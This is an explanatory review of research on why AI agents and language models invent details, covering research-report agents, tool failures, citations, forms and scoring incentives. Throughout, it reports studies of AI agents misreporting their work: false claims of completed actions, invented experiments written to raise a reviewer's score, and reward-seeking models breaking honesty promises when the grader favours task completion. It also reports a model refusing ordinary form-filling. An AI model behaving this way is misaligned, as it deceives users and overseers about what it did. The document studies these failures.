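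The newest models do better on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task would normally require a web search but the search tool is unavailable. A model fails if its final message doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a later version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly sixteen times as often as its direct successor, GPT-6 Sol.

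A second test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports, such as false claims about completed actions or checks. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra and, in the later version of the test, nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. These ratios show clear progress between generations, but they don't measure how often models make false reports in everyday use. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behavior.

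OpenAI also replayed about 50,000 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and had a model look for misconduct in the agent's reasoning. Minor problems appeared in 14.80% of tasks, down from 19.67% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and concealed uncertainty and deception were among the categories that fell most. Some of the improvement on tests could come from models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 4.76% of the replayed tasks, up from 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which any of the models mentioned this, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious problems, so stated suspicion does not explain that reduction.

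OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. Such a report could expose omissions that the agent can detect, such as a test it skipped. It would be less useful for the sales table with half its rows missing, because the agent had not detected the problem.

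## Research agents that draw conclusions too early

A research agent takes a question, searches the web and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. The agent can run short of material even when all its tools work. Its searches may not find what the report needs, or the task may require something no search can supply, such as interviews. By the time it runs short, the agent has often settled on an outline, and sometimes on a conclusion.

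### Planning, searching and writing

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides an agent's work into planning, searching, reading, analysing and synthesising steps. The agent chooses each step based on its current plan, evidence and notes, then adds the result to that material. When it stops, it writes the report from what it has gathered. An early plan therefore influences every later step, much as an early token influences all the tokens after it.

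Agents differ in when they fix the outline. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that write an outline first and then search for material to fill it. Such an outline depends on what the model remembers from training, which may be out of date. Other systems search first and then write a fixed outline based on whatever that search found. The simplest systems gather everything and then write the report without an outline, which tends to make it incoherent.

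WebWeaver alternates between searching and outlining. One model, the planner, stores quotations and data in a memory and numbers each item. It then expands or rearranges the outline and lists the supporting items next to each section. When the planner judges the outline complete, a second model writes the report one section at a time, reading only the evidence listed for that section.

In this arrangement, an unsupported heading has no numbers beside it, so the lack of evidence is visible before anyone writes the section. But the outline is still fixed once the planner stops. The writing model can retrieve stored evidence, write or finish, but it cannot search again.

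*ScaffoldAgent* (2026) reports that a fixed outline can drift away from the evidence as a report grows, while an outline that the agent keeps updating gathers duplicate branches and misplaced sections. WebWeaver had the highest citation accuracy of the systems it was compared with. However, it changed both the outlining and the way the writer receives evidence, so that result alone doesn't show that a flexible outline prevents invented details.

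### Headings without material

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a team at the electronics company OPPO sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into fourteen types. Five language models proposed categories, and human experts helped refine them.

| Stage | Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Misunderstood the request | 10.55% |
| Reasoning | Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
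| Reasoning | Analysis too narrow | 0.90% |
| Reasoning | Rigid planning | 5.60% |
| Retrieval | Gathered too little outside information | 16.30% |
| Retrieval | Overlooked or misused information it had found | 2.26% |
| Retrieval | Failed to reconcile information from different sources | 2.91% |
| Retrieval | Presented weak sources as if they were strong | 2.91% |
| Retrieval | Did not verify sources or facts | 8.72% |
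| Writing | Padding | 2.51% |
| Writing | Poor structure | 2.26% |
| Writing | Wrong format, style or content for the task | 10.73% |
| Writing | Vague or overconfident claims | 4.31% |
| Writing | Invented professional-looking content | 18.95% |

Invented content was the largest category in the table, at 19% of failures. One report can contain several failures, so the share of reports with invented content may differ.

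The categories also overlap. In one case, Perplexity's agent had to review twenty years of research on chemicals that protect carbon steel from corrosion, using statistics from publication databases. It planned eleven chapters but then could not access the databases. It kept the plan and made up content to fill the chapters. The OPPO team classified this as rigid planning, although the result was invented content. The 5.60% therefore doesn't measure how many invented details came from a rigid plan.

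The corrosion case fits the early commitment explanation well, because the agent chose its chapters before it knew whether it could fill them. It was also writing free text, so it could have dropped a chapter or explained that the data were unavailable. But the user had asked for the statistics, and an agent that wrote its outline later would have had the same request to meet.

Another task was to write an evaluation of software plug-ins that included user interviews and performance measurements. The agent couldn't interview anyone, and its report contained no interviews, but readers could take phrases such as "Some users report issues with data synchronization" to mean that someone had asked users. A language model wrote the analysis that criticises this wording, and the example is ambiguous because users also report such problems in online forums.

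Another agent with a similar task left the interviews out, and the OPPO team counted that as a failure too, because the report contained neither real nor simulated interviews. The agent could probably have met this requirement honestly only by finding interviews that someone else had published or by labelling its own as simulated.

Many of the study's tasks have similar requirements. The researchers started from 100 shorter questions in an existing test and had experts expand them. One original question was how a person's need for closure affects their acceptance of misinformation. The expanded version requires a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 references.

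This is close to the ideal comparison, which would pose the same question with a more demanding template. Most systems' citations were less accurate on the expanded tasks. But the longer template may not be the cause, because the experts made the tasks harder in several ways at once and the checking software could not open some of the cited pages.

Agents also dealt with missing material without inventing anything. One agent had to write at least 10,000 words on AI-generated content in schools and repeated the same policy guidelines in three chapters. Another had to rank the world's ten leading quantum network research groups and instead explained how to produce such a ranking.

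Invented content tended to occur together with poor retrieval. This suggests that agents invent what they have not found, but hard tasks could also cause both failures, and reviewers may be quicker to call content invented when they see that a report lacks sources.

Across whole agents, the link between retrieval errors and writing errors is weak. The OPPO team publishes scores on a nonlinear scale, which can be converted back into error counts. Over 100 tasks, Kimi K2 made 38 retrieval errors and 87 writing errors, while OpenAI's o3 agent made 74 retrieval errors and 71 writing errors. This is only a rough check because the writing errors include wrong formats as well as invented details. Still, finding more material evidently does not guarantee a better report.

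### Invented experiments and misplaced numbers

An agent can also be asked for missing content after the outline is written. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that writes research papers and revises them after comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer asked for more thorough ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, the writing agent often made them up, and its review score then went up.

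Even when told not to invent data, the agent tended to do so unless it also received enough real results. The reviewer's comment had created a new slot in an existing paper, so an early outline cannot fully explain the invented data. Given the higher score, a system trained on such reviews could learn to invent experiments.

An unsupported number in an AI-written paper is not always an invention. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 135 papers that nine agents had written about fifteen open research problems. Only 21 had passed an integrity check by a language model. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and looked for each number's source in the agent's files.

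About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run, so they were copying errors rather than fabrications. The true share of copied numbers may be somewhat lower, because the files can contain thousands of results and an invented number may match one by chance.

The distinction affects how one should check a report. Software that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87 to 95% of misplaced numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the surrounding words identify the right result. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it approved to a proper source. But they could also trace most of the numbers it did not approve, so a lack of approval is poor evidence that a number was invented.

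### Early errors that spread

A finished report doesn't show when its errors arose, so in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed six agents through the whole research process. They reconstructed each agent's plans and interim summaries from what its website displayed, split them into single actions and claims, and used software to compare the claims with the pages the agent had retrieved.

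The study used 100 tasks, most of them chosen because other agents had hallucinated on them, so the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. Between 10 and 15% of claims had no support in the retrieved material. Another 7 to 21% had a citation to a page that did not support them.

To see how errors spread, Zhan and colleagues linked a false claim to an earlier one if one logically entailed the other, and linked a planned action to a false claim if the action relied on it. They then divided each run into thirds. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third. But an open-source agent from Salesforce made over 40% of its errors in the last third.

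The early peak is weaker evidence of a "domino effect" than it appears. An early error has more later steps it can be linked to, and the first error in a chain always comes before the others. A linked error may also repeat the earlier false claim in other words. Only 0.2 to 1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier hallucination, although a single bad plan can still ruin a report.

The agents also relied more on what they found early. They used less and less of the retrieved text as a run went on, even though the later pages tended to be more relevant to the question. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect and suggest that the agents may converge too soon on their first findings. But if the later pages were relevant but mostly repeated facts the agents already had, the agents had good reason to use them less.

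Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 inside the Salesforce agent barely changed how much it favored early material or how late its errors spread. The test covered only 20 tasks, but it suggests that the way the software organizes the work contributes to both patterns.

Half of the 100 tasks called for a short answer. In 25 of these, the researchers had changed a detail, such as a date, so that no correct answer existed. Google's agent never recognised these questions as unanswerable, while Salesforce's did so 80% of the time. But Salesforce's agent reported "no answer" for 80% of all short-answer questions, so it gave up about equally often on questions that had answers. It answered none of the answerable questions correctly.

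Zhan and colleagues had a language model look for the first decisive error behind each wrong short answer. For most agents, this error was often an invented claim in an interim summary. In other runs, the model found no error until the end, where the commercial agents often made up an answer and Salesforce's agent reported that it had found no answer. If the earlier steps were sound, snowballing cannot explain these made-up answers, and the agents invented them when they had to fill the answer slot.

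### An instruction to commit

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of commitment inside the model and then directly changed the point at which the agent committed, which none of the studies above did.

Their agent used Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions from HotpotQA, many of which require facts from several documents. Each step consisted of a thought, an action such as a search, and the result. They ran 100 questions ten times each and compared the model's internal states at step 4 across runs of the same question. They also measured how much the number of steps varied between runs:

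variation = standard deviation of the number of steps / average number of steps

If ten runs take 12 steps on average with a standard deviation of 1.2, the variation is 0.1.

When the internal states were more alike, the number of steps varied less, with a correlation of −0.35. The pattern also appeared in two other models. Much of it arises because runs that have retrieved similar text tend to have similar internal states and to continue in similar ways. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the internal states added nothing detectable to the prediction. On the harder half of the questions, the internal states did not correlate with the variation even before this adjustment.

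Similar internal states did not indicate a correct answer either. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, similarity averaged 0.90 for questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly and 0.93 for those where it mostly repeated the same wrong answer. This matches what researchers found within single answers, where models can settle early on either a right or a wrong answer.

For the direct test, Mehta and Datta added text to the prompt at step 3. One version told the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy and not to change it or start over. The other, a filler of the same length, told it to carry on as normal. A third group of runs had no added text. All three groups had the same first steps.

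| Text added at step 3 | Variation in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler, but part of that difference may come from the filler, which seems to have disrupted the agent. Compared with no added text, the reduction was only 15% and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Committing made the agent more consistent, but its accuracy was about the same as with the filler.

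The instruction didn't reduce accuracy much either. Without added text, the agent was consistently right on 89 of the 100 questions, and with the instruction it remained so on 88 of those. It was consistently wrong on four questions and stayed wrong on all four. With so few errors, the test shows little about whether commitment makes an agent stick to a mistake. There is slight evidence that it might, because accuracy also tended to fall a little on the questions where variation fell most.

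This is a rare experiment that manipulates commitment itself, but it does not test whether commitment causes fabrication. The agent committed to a strategy rather than an answer or an outline, and it could usually find the facts it needed. One could repeat the experiment without the document that contains the answer, and count how often the agent invents an answer with and without the instruction.

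### Checking a conclusion before accepting it

If early conclusions mislead an agent, making them harder to accept and easier to withdraw might help. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. DeepRewind is an addition to Open Deep Research, a freely available research agent, and doesn't change how that agent searches or writes.

DeepRewind first records the state of the research as a graph of sources, evidence, claims, competing hypotheses, plans and draft passages. The links show which evidence supports or contradicts a claim and which plans or passages depend on it. The system may add to its own claims and plans, but it cannot invent or rewrite a source.

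In the paper's example, a research agent is investigating whether new nuclear power or renewables with storage would be the better basis for net-zero electricity grids by 2050. Given the evidence so far, the hypothesis that renewables should be the default choice has a plausibility of 62%, and the hypothesis that the mix should include nuclear power has a plausibility of 38%. The agent is about to adopt the first hypothesis as its main conclusion, and a draft passage already relies on it.

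Before the agent can do so, a language model predicts how the commitment would change the graph. DeepRewind uses three scores between 0 and 1:

- κ measures how much the commitment would narrow the range of hypotheses. It is the drop in entropy, divided by the highest possible entropy. At 62% and 38%, entropy is about 96% of its maximum for two hypotheses, so treating one as certain would give a κ of about 0.96.
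- λ is the share of the evidence about the claim that contradicts it, weighted by reliability. Accepting the claim would push that evidence aside.
- γ estimates how much work the agent would have to redo if the claim turned out to be wrong.

The system also estimates c, the chance that later research would expose a mistake. With equal weights, the risk is

risk = (κ + λ + γ) / 3 × (1 − c)

DeepRewind allows the commitment if the risk is at most 0.35. The risk is the average score multiplied by the chance that a mistake would not be exposed later. Scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 average 0.4. If the chance of exposing a mistake later is 0.5, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the agent may commit. If that chance is only 0.1, the risk rises to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the system blocks the same commitment because the agent is less likely to find out that it was wrong.

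A separate rule blocks any claim that has substantial evidence on both sides and a degree of belief near one half. In the energy example, DeepRewind recommends waiting and searching for evidence about extreme weather and long-term storage.

However, these rules don't require a claim to have any support. If there is no evidence either way, the formula sets λ to zero. An invented sales figure that favors no hypothesis and that nothing else depends on would also have κ and γ near zero, so it would pass. The rules are designed to catch conclusions that would be hard to reverse, and many invented details would be easy to reverse.

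After committing to a conclusion, DeepRewind keeps checking new evidence. It withdraws the conclusion if a sufficiently reliable source clearly contradicts it and belief in the claim has dropped below 0.5. It then follows the links and marks plans and draft passages that depend on the conclusion as out of date, but keeps any finding that has independent support. In the energy example, the agent would lose its main conclusion and the passage based on it but keep its evidence about the cost of renewables.

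### Fewer overturned conclusions

Abaskohi and colleagues tested DeepRewind on two sets of 100 research tasks with reference lists of findings. Recall is the share of the listed findings that a report contains, and precision is the share of a report's findings that match the list. Across four models and both sets, recall rose by an average of 3.6 points and precision by 3.1.

They also switched parts of the system off. These results are for GPT-4o, with recall and precision from one of the two sets:

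| Version | Commitments later overturned | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 31.7% | 16.2% | 55.8% |
| Withdrawal only | 31.2% | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| Check before committing only | 14.5% | 19.0% | 58.2% |
| Both | 13.1% | 19.6% | 58.7% |

The check before committing accounts for nearly all of the drop in overturned commitments. Withdrawal could hardly lower that number, because it includes overturned commitments that the system later withdraws. Withdrawal did improve the reports somewhat, even without the check.

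Waiting lowers the first figure almost automatically, because a later commitment leaves less time for new evidence to overturn it. An agent that stopped looking for contrary evidence would also score well. The gains in recall and precision matter because they show that the agent did not simply commit to less and write worse reports.

Another experiment provides clearer evidence that an agent's early beliefs affect its results. Abaskohi and colleagues generated five competing answers to each question and started the agent with either the most or the least plausible one. Starting with the least plausible answer instead of the most plausible lowered the original agent's recall from 17.5% to 12.9% and its precision from 57.1% to 50.3%. It also raised the share of commitments that later evidence overturned from 24.0% to 46.4%. DeepRewind reduced the effect but did not remove it, with recall of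 17.9% when it started with the least plausible answer and 20.5% when it started with the most plausible.

The starting belief evidently affected what ended up in the report, but whether it made the agent invent anything is less clear. A finding that doesn't match the reference list may be invented, misread, or true but missing from the list. The share of overturned commitments measures conclusions that later evidence contradicted, but an agent can reach such a conclusion by reasoning sensibly from incomplete evidence.

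Nobody has checked separately whether the prediction model's estimates are accurate. The tasks came with no correct values for the risk scores, so Abaskohi and colleagues could judge the predictions only by their effect on the reports. When they used other language models for the predictions, recall stayed between 18.8 and 20.1%, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on one model. They chose the best of a few settings, so the gains may be a little smaller on new tasks. The extra work made the agent about 14% slower.

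Agents can sometimes revise their conclusions without such a system. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents ran experiments and wrote research papers. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results. The researchers read the agents' raw output and code and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments, although 7 of 11 people surveyed had expected the agents to cherry-pick. Two projects are too few to show how common this is. These agents also had an advantage over the one writing about corrosion, because they had experimental results to report in place of the claims they dropped.

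## Which explanation fits the cases

In every case where models invented details, something had fixed the shape of the answer early, so an early template cannot by itself decide between the explanations. The cases do differ in what set the template, whether the model had an opt-out and whether it could revise. (The studies of when a model settles on its answer are not in the table, because they measured timing and not invented details.)

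| Case | What fixed the template | When | Opt-out | Revision | What models invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | The model's own first word | Before any working | Available in free text | Possible later in the text, but rare | Factors, senators, flights |
| Required form fields | The developer's schema | Before the answer began | None in closed lists; free-text fields could hold a disclaimer | None within the form | Moods, themes, quotes |
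| Reference lists | The number of entries requested and the fields in each | Before the answer began | Often only for minor fields such as the DOI | Only with a separate revision step | Authors, titles, venues |
| Proofs | The user's request, sometimes for a false result | Before the model had a proof | A partial result, unless the prompt ruled it out | While reasoning, or between drafts in larger systems | Lemmas, citations, premises |
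| Failed tools | The user's question and the instruction to answer it | Before the tool replied | Available in free text | Possible until the final message | Balances, totals, finished work |
| Research reports | The user's required sections and the agent's outline | Before or during the search | Available, though the user had asked for the content | Only in systems that could reopen the plan | Interviews, statistics, experiments |

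Models invented details in every row, including those where they could have written that the information was missing. Comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows, because within a row researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same.

### Consistency with earlier words

If a model treats what it has already committed to as fixed and writes details that fit, then changing the early commitment should change the invented details, even if the question stays the same.

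Cox and colleagues came close to testing this by altering a model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning. *Committed Before Reasoning* reports that the alteration changed the answer in over half of the cases. When the new answer was wrong, the reasoning sometimes stated false premises that supported it, as the explanation predicts. In other cases the premises were true but did not support the answer, and quite often they were false and did not support it either. That last pattern suggests the alteration also made the reasoning worse in general.

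Gai and colleagues saw something similar without altering any internal state. During training on number puzzles, one version of their model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only the final equation. When they asked it to explain its thinking on 100 puzzles, its explanations contained 169 flaws, compared with 2 from a version that normally wrote out its reasoning. The flawed explanations look like justifications added after the answer was chosen. But the first version was also much less accurate (59% against 98%), so it may instead have become bad at reasoning in writing.

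Outside material that arrives early can have the same effect. When Abaskohi and colleagues planted evidence against a claim at the start of a research task, the original agent adopted the planted position without independent support in 62% of runs.

Consistency explains later false claims better than the first one. It accounts well for o3's story about its laptop, in which each new detail backed up an earlier claim, but it doesn't explain why the model first said it had run code. It also fits poorly with the reference lists, where errors levelled off after the third entry, and with the research agents that made no detectable error until they had to give a final answer.

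Committing early to an answer also doesn't always lead to invention. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked nine models and found many steps written after the answer had apparently stabilized. They call these steps "confabulated", meaning only that the steps left the answer unchanged, not that they contained false facts. A model that has the information it needs can commit early and then write a redundant but true explanation.

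### A missing opt-out

If the lack of an opt-out is the cause, a model that can detect a gap should report it as soon as the template allows. The case that best fits this explanation is GPT-5.5 on Usman's forms, where it reported gaps when given opt-outs and its rate of invention fell from 100% to 0%.

Other models in the same experiment departed from the prediction in both directions. Most of the open models did not use the opt-outs, while Claude Haiku refused to fill in the form without opt-outs.

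A model answering in free text can always add a warning, but models seldom do. In the account-balance test, a model could have relayed a doubtful value and said that it might be wrong. Sethi and colleagues found that one of 5,111 answers did this.

Giving a model "I abstain" as a possible reply may matter more than just permitting it to abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to twelve versions of four small open models. When the prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, they abstained 20% of the time on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

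That one line had a large effect, but it did not make the models use the opt-out more carefully. When they had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right, so with the line they must have declined many questions they could have answered. Moon also cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions under a threshold of only 10%.

The status line may have been just as indiscriminate, since its test included no working tools.

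### Reward for complete answers

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer containing invented details.

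Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. A model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The argument holds even if nobody wants models to invent things.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

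p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, no penalty | Average score for answering, penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
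| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right.

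The same experiment shows how ordinary scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalties stated in the questions, the safeguard improved every model's score.

Smaller models hardly respond to the stated threshold. Raising it from 50 to 90% should have increased abstention, but in Moon's tests abstention fell by 0.8 points when the prompt named "I abstain" and by 5.5 points when it did not. Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule perfectly), they averaged 0.037.

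Other tests that told models the scoring rule had partly similar results. *I-CALM* (2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in one version, 0.4 for "I don't know". That bonus raises the confidence above which answering has the higher expected score from 50% to 70%. According to Moon, the models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty and, according to Moon, found that abstention barely changed.

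These failures don't count against the reward explanation, because a rule in the prompt does not undo a habit formed in training. If years of tests have favored guessing, models should keep guessing even after a one-sentence instruction to stop. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) measures the habit more directly by scoring commercial question-answering products with a penalty of 4 without disclosing it. Neither kind of test shows where the habit came from.

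Answering that requires changing the reward during training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains with essentially the same rule on a smaller scale. At a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer scores 0.25, a wrong one scores −0.75 and abstaining scores 0. The paper points out that this reward does not give a model information about how likely its answers are to be correct. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that training on stated targets made confidence match accuracy about as well as rival methods did. Moon had less success with one 7-billion-parameter model, whose decisions did not consistently follow thresholds missing from its training.

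The work on livestream products is closer to the cases in the table. In that work, a heavier penalty for answering without evidence reduced unsupported values. Rewards can evidently change how often a model invents details, but this doesn't prove that the usual rewards caused the invented details.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for that cause in citations. Naboulsi gave twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. Base models, which have had only pretraining, fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 56.7% for models with further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in the original three base models, a difference of 47.8 points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer without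 citations had a smaller effect.

So far, this is what the reward explanation predicts. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that further training would raise fabrication most in the cases that most encouraged inventing a citation. That pattern did not appear, even after three more models were added to the analysis. Naboulsi concludes that the reward explanation is possible but unproven, because the models may simply have learned to follow instructions.

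The result seems to conflict with the lists of computer science references, where a base model did slightly worse than its instruction-tuned version. The template may explain the difference, since both versions had to fill the same five fields for those lists, whereas a base model in Naboulsi's study could give no citation at all. Further training may therefore make models more likely to use a template when a user asks for one, without making the entries less accurate.

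A model might also work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) tested this on unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points during reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reverses the two. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

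The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate before it had seen any documents was also close to 87%. With more reinforcement learning, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

This is strong evidence that training can produce a model that finishes tasks at the expense of honesty. It is weaker evidence about invented details, because breaking a promise in a staged conflict differs from filling in an author's name, and because the released version of o3 had further training.

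Differences between models also favor an explanation that involves training. All of these models write one token after another, so that alone can't explain why some invent details much more often than others. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the rate of fabricated references ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of agents under pressure, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved deceptively in 2.15% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate, in more than 14%. Differences in knowledge and skill could also contribute to these gaps. Haiku's refusals are stronger evidence for the role of training, because Sonnet, a larger Claude model, filled in the same forms. Usman suggests that developers train models to treat a required format as a strict rule and abstention as only a preference, so models follow the format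 unless their training has covered the conflict.

### Missing or unnoticed information

A model can't report a gap that it fails to detect. If that failure is the main cause of invented details, making the gap obvious should stop them, even when the template and the request stay the same.

The tool failures support this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave a dishonest answer after a visible error, even though the same prompt produced dishonest answers elsewhere. In the longer tasks, agents did worst with truncated tables, which showed no sign of a problem. The support tickets may be another example, since Sonnet invented nothing when the ticket included a statement that nobody had transcribed the call.

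Theory also gives a reason to expect errors on facts that a model must remember. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model with only pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so the model can't work out the ones it failed to learn. The same should hold for an obscure paper's author list, and models did much better on well-known papers than on recent ones.

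Ignorance cannot explain the invented details in GPT-5.5's forms, because the model reported that replies were missing when it answered in prose. Nor can ignorance explain why GPT-5 argued for false statements when it could prove the true versions, or why models invented flights when they had been given the full list.

A model can lack information, and it can also fail to notice that the information is missing. Most of the inventions in the table could occur only because the model lacked information, but that does little to explain why it didn't admit the gap. Failure to notice the gap explains the truncated tables well. In intermediate cases, a model could recognize the problem but didn't check for it until something prompted it to, as with the redacted balances before Sethi and colleagues added the status line.

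### What the model commits to

The effect of the status line is hard to explain if early commitment causes invented details. The model writes this line first, yet it removed nearly all the dishonest answers, whereas an opening "No" led GPT-4 to invent factors of a prime number.

Both commitments come at the same place in the text, but the model writes "FAILED" after receiving the tool's reply and "No" before doing the division. A commitment is premature if it comes before the evidence it depends on, wherever it appears in the answer. Mehta and Datta similarly call an agent's commitment premature only when settling early prevents useful revision.

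A late commitment can also lead to false statements. The agents in simulated apps filled in their status field at the end of the task, and in most failed runs they wrote "success".

The effect also depends on what the model commits to. Writing "FAILED" settles whether there is any evidence and leaves nothing to invent, while writing "Frustrated" settles the answer itself. A user's wording can also settle the answer before the model writes anything. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave seventeen models coding requests designed to elicit invented details. The rate of invention was highest, at 63 to 64%, when the request sounded like settled routine work, such as writing internal documentation or moving a service. Requests that mentioned a deadline or came from a senior colleague had rates in the middle. All these requests arrived before the answer, so timing can't explain the difference. A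 request for routine documentation of a feature implies that the feature exists, and the model has to reject that premise before it can answer honestly.

This suggests that the explanations apply at different stages. A slot that the model can't fill properly gives it an opportunity to invent a detail. Whether it invents that first detail seems to depend on whether it detects the problem and whether its training and the format favor reporting it. Consistency with the first invention then helps explain why more follow. In long answers, *Reliability Scales Inversely* prevented later unsupported claims by intervening after the first.

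### Opt-outs and revision as remedies

Researchers have mostly tested opt-outs and revision in different cases.

Researchers tested opt-outs in forms, after tool failures, on short factual questions and in requests for citations. The opt-outs worked very well for GPT-5.5 and the status line but poorly for most open models in forms, and Moon's small models used them indiscriminately. Naboulsi's citation study included a prompt that allowed models to abstain, but they almost never did. The proof experiments did not compare prompts with and without an opt-out. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that a system for writing proofs should require every key claim to be derived, backed by a checked source or marked as unverified. Marking a claim as unverified would be an opt-out for a single step.

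The tests of revision covered short answers, references, proofs and research reports. Fine-tuning taught Llama to withdraw most of its wrong names, and checking references against fetched records in a separate pass corrected many of them. The proof system QED could change its plan, but its results don't isolate the effect of doing so.

DeepRewind allows a cleaner comparison. Checking a conclusion before committing to it helped more than withdrawing it afterwards. The check only postpones a conclusion, so it is neither an opt-out nor a revision. It helped little unless it could block the agent. When Abaskohi and colleagues recorded the evidence and predicted the risks without acting on them, later evidence still overturned 30.9% of conclusions, compared with 31.7% for the original agent.

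Revision works best when something can reveal the mistake, such as a database record or a later source. If a model invents the mood of a customer whose call nobody transcribed, nothing will contradict it, so letting the model decline to give a mood is the better remedy. By contrast, a research agent that backed the wrong hypothesis had evidence when it committed, and it needs to be able to change its hypothesis when better evidence arrives.

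Neither remedy helps much when a table has lost half its rows without an error message, because nothing prompts the model to use either one. Sethi and colleagues propose that software should turn unusable replies into explicit errors before the model reads them. Their results suggest this would help, but they have not tested it, and the software would first have to detect the missing rows.
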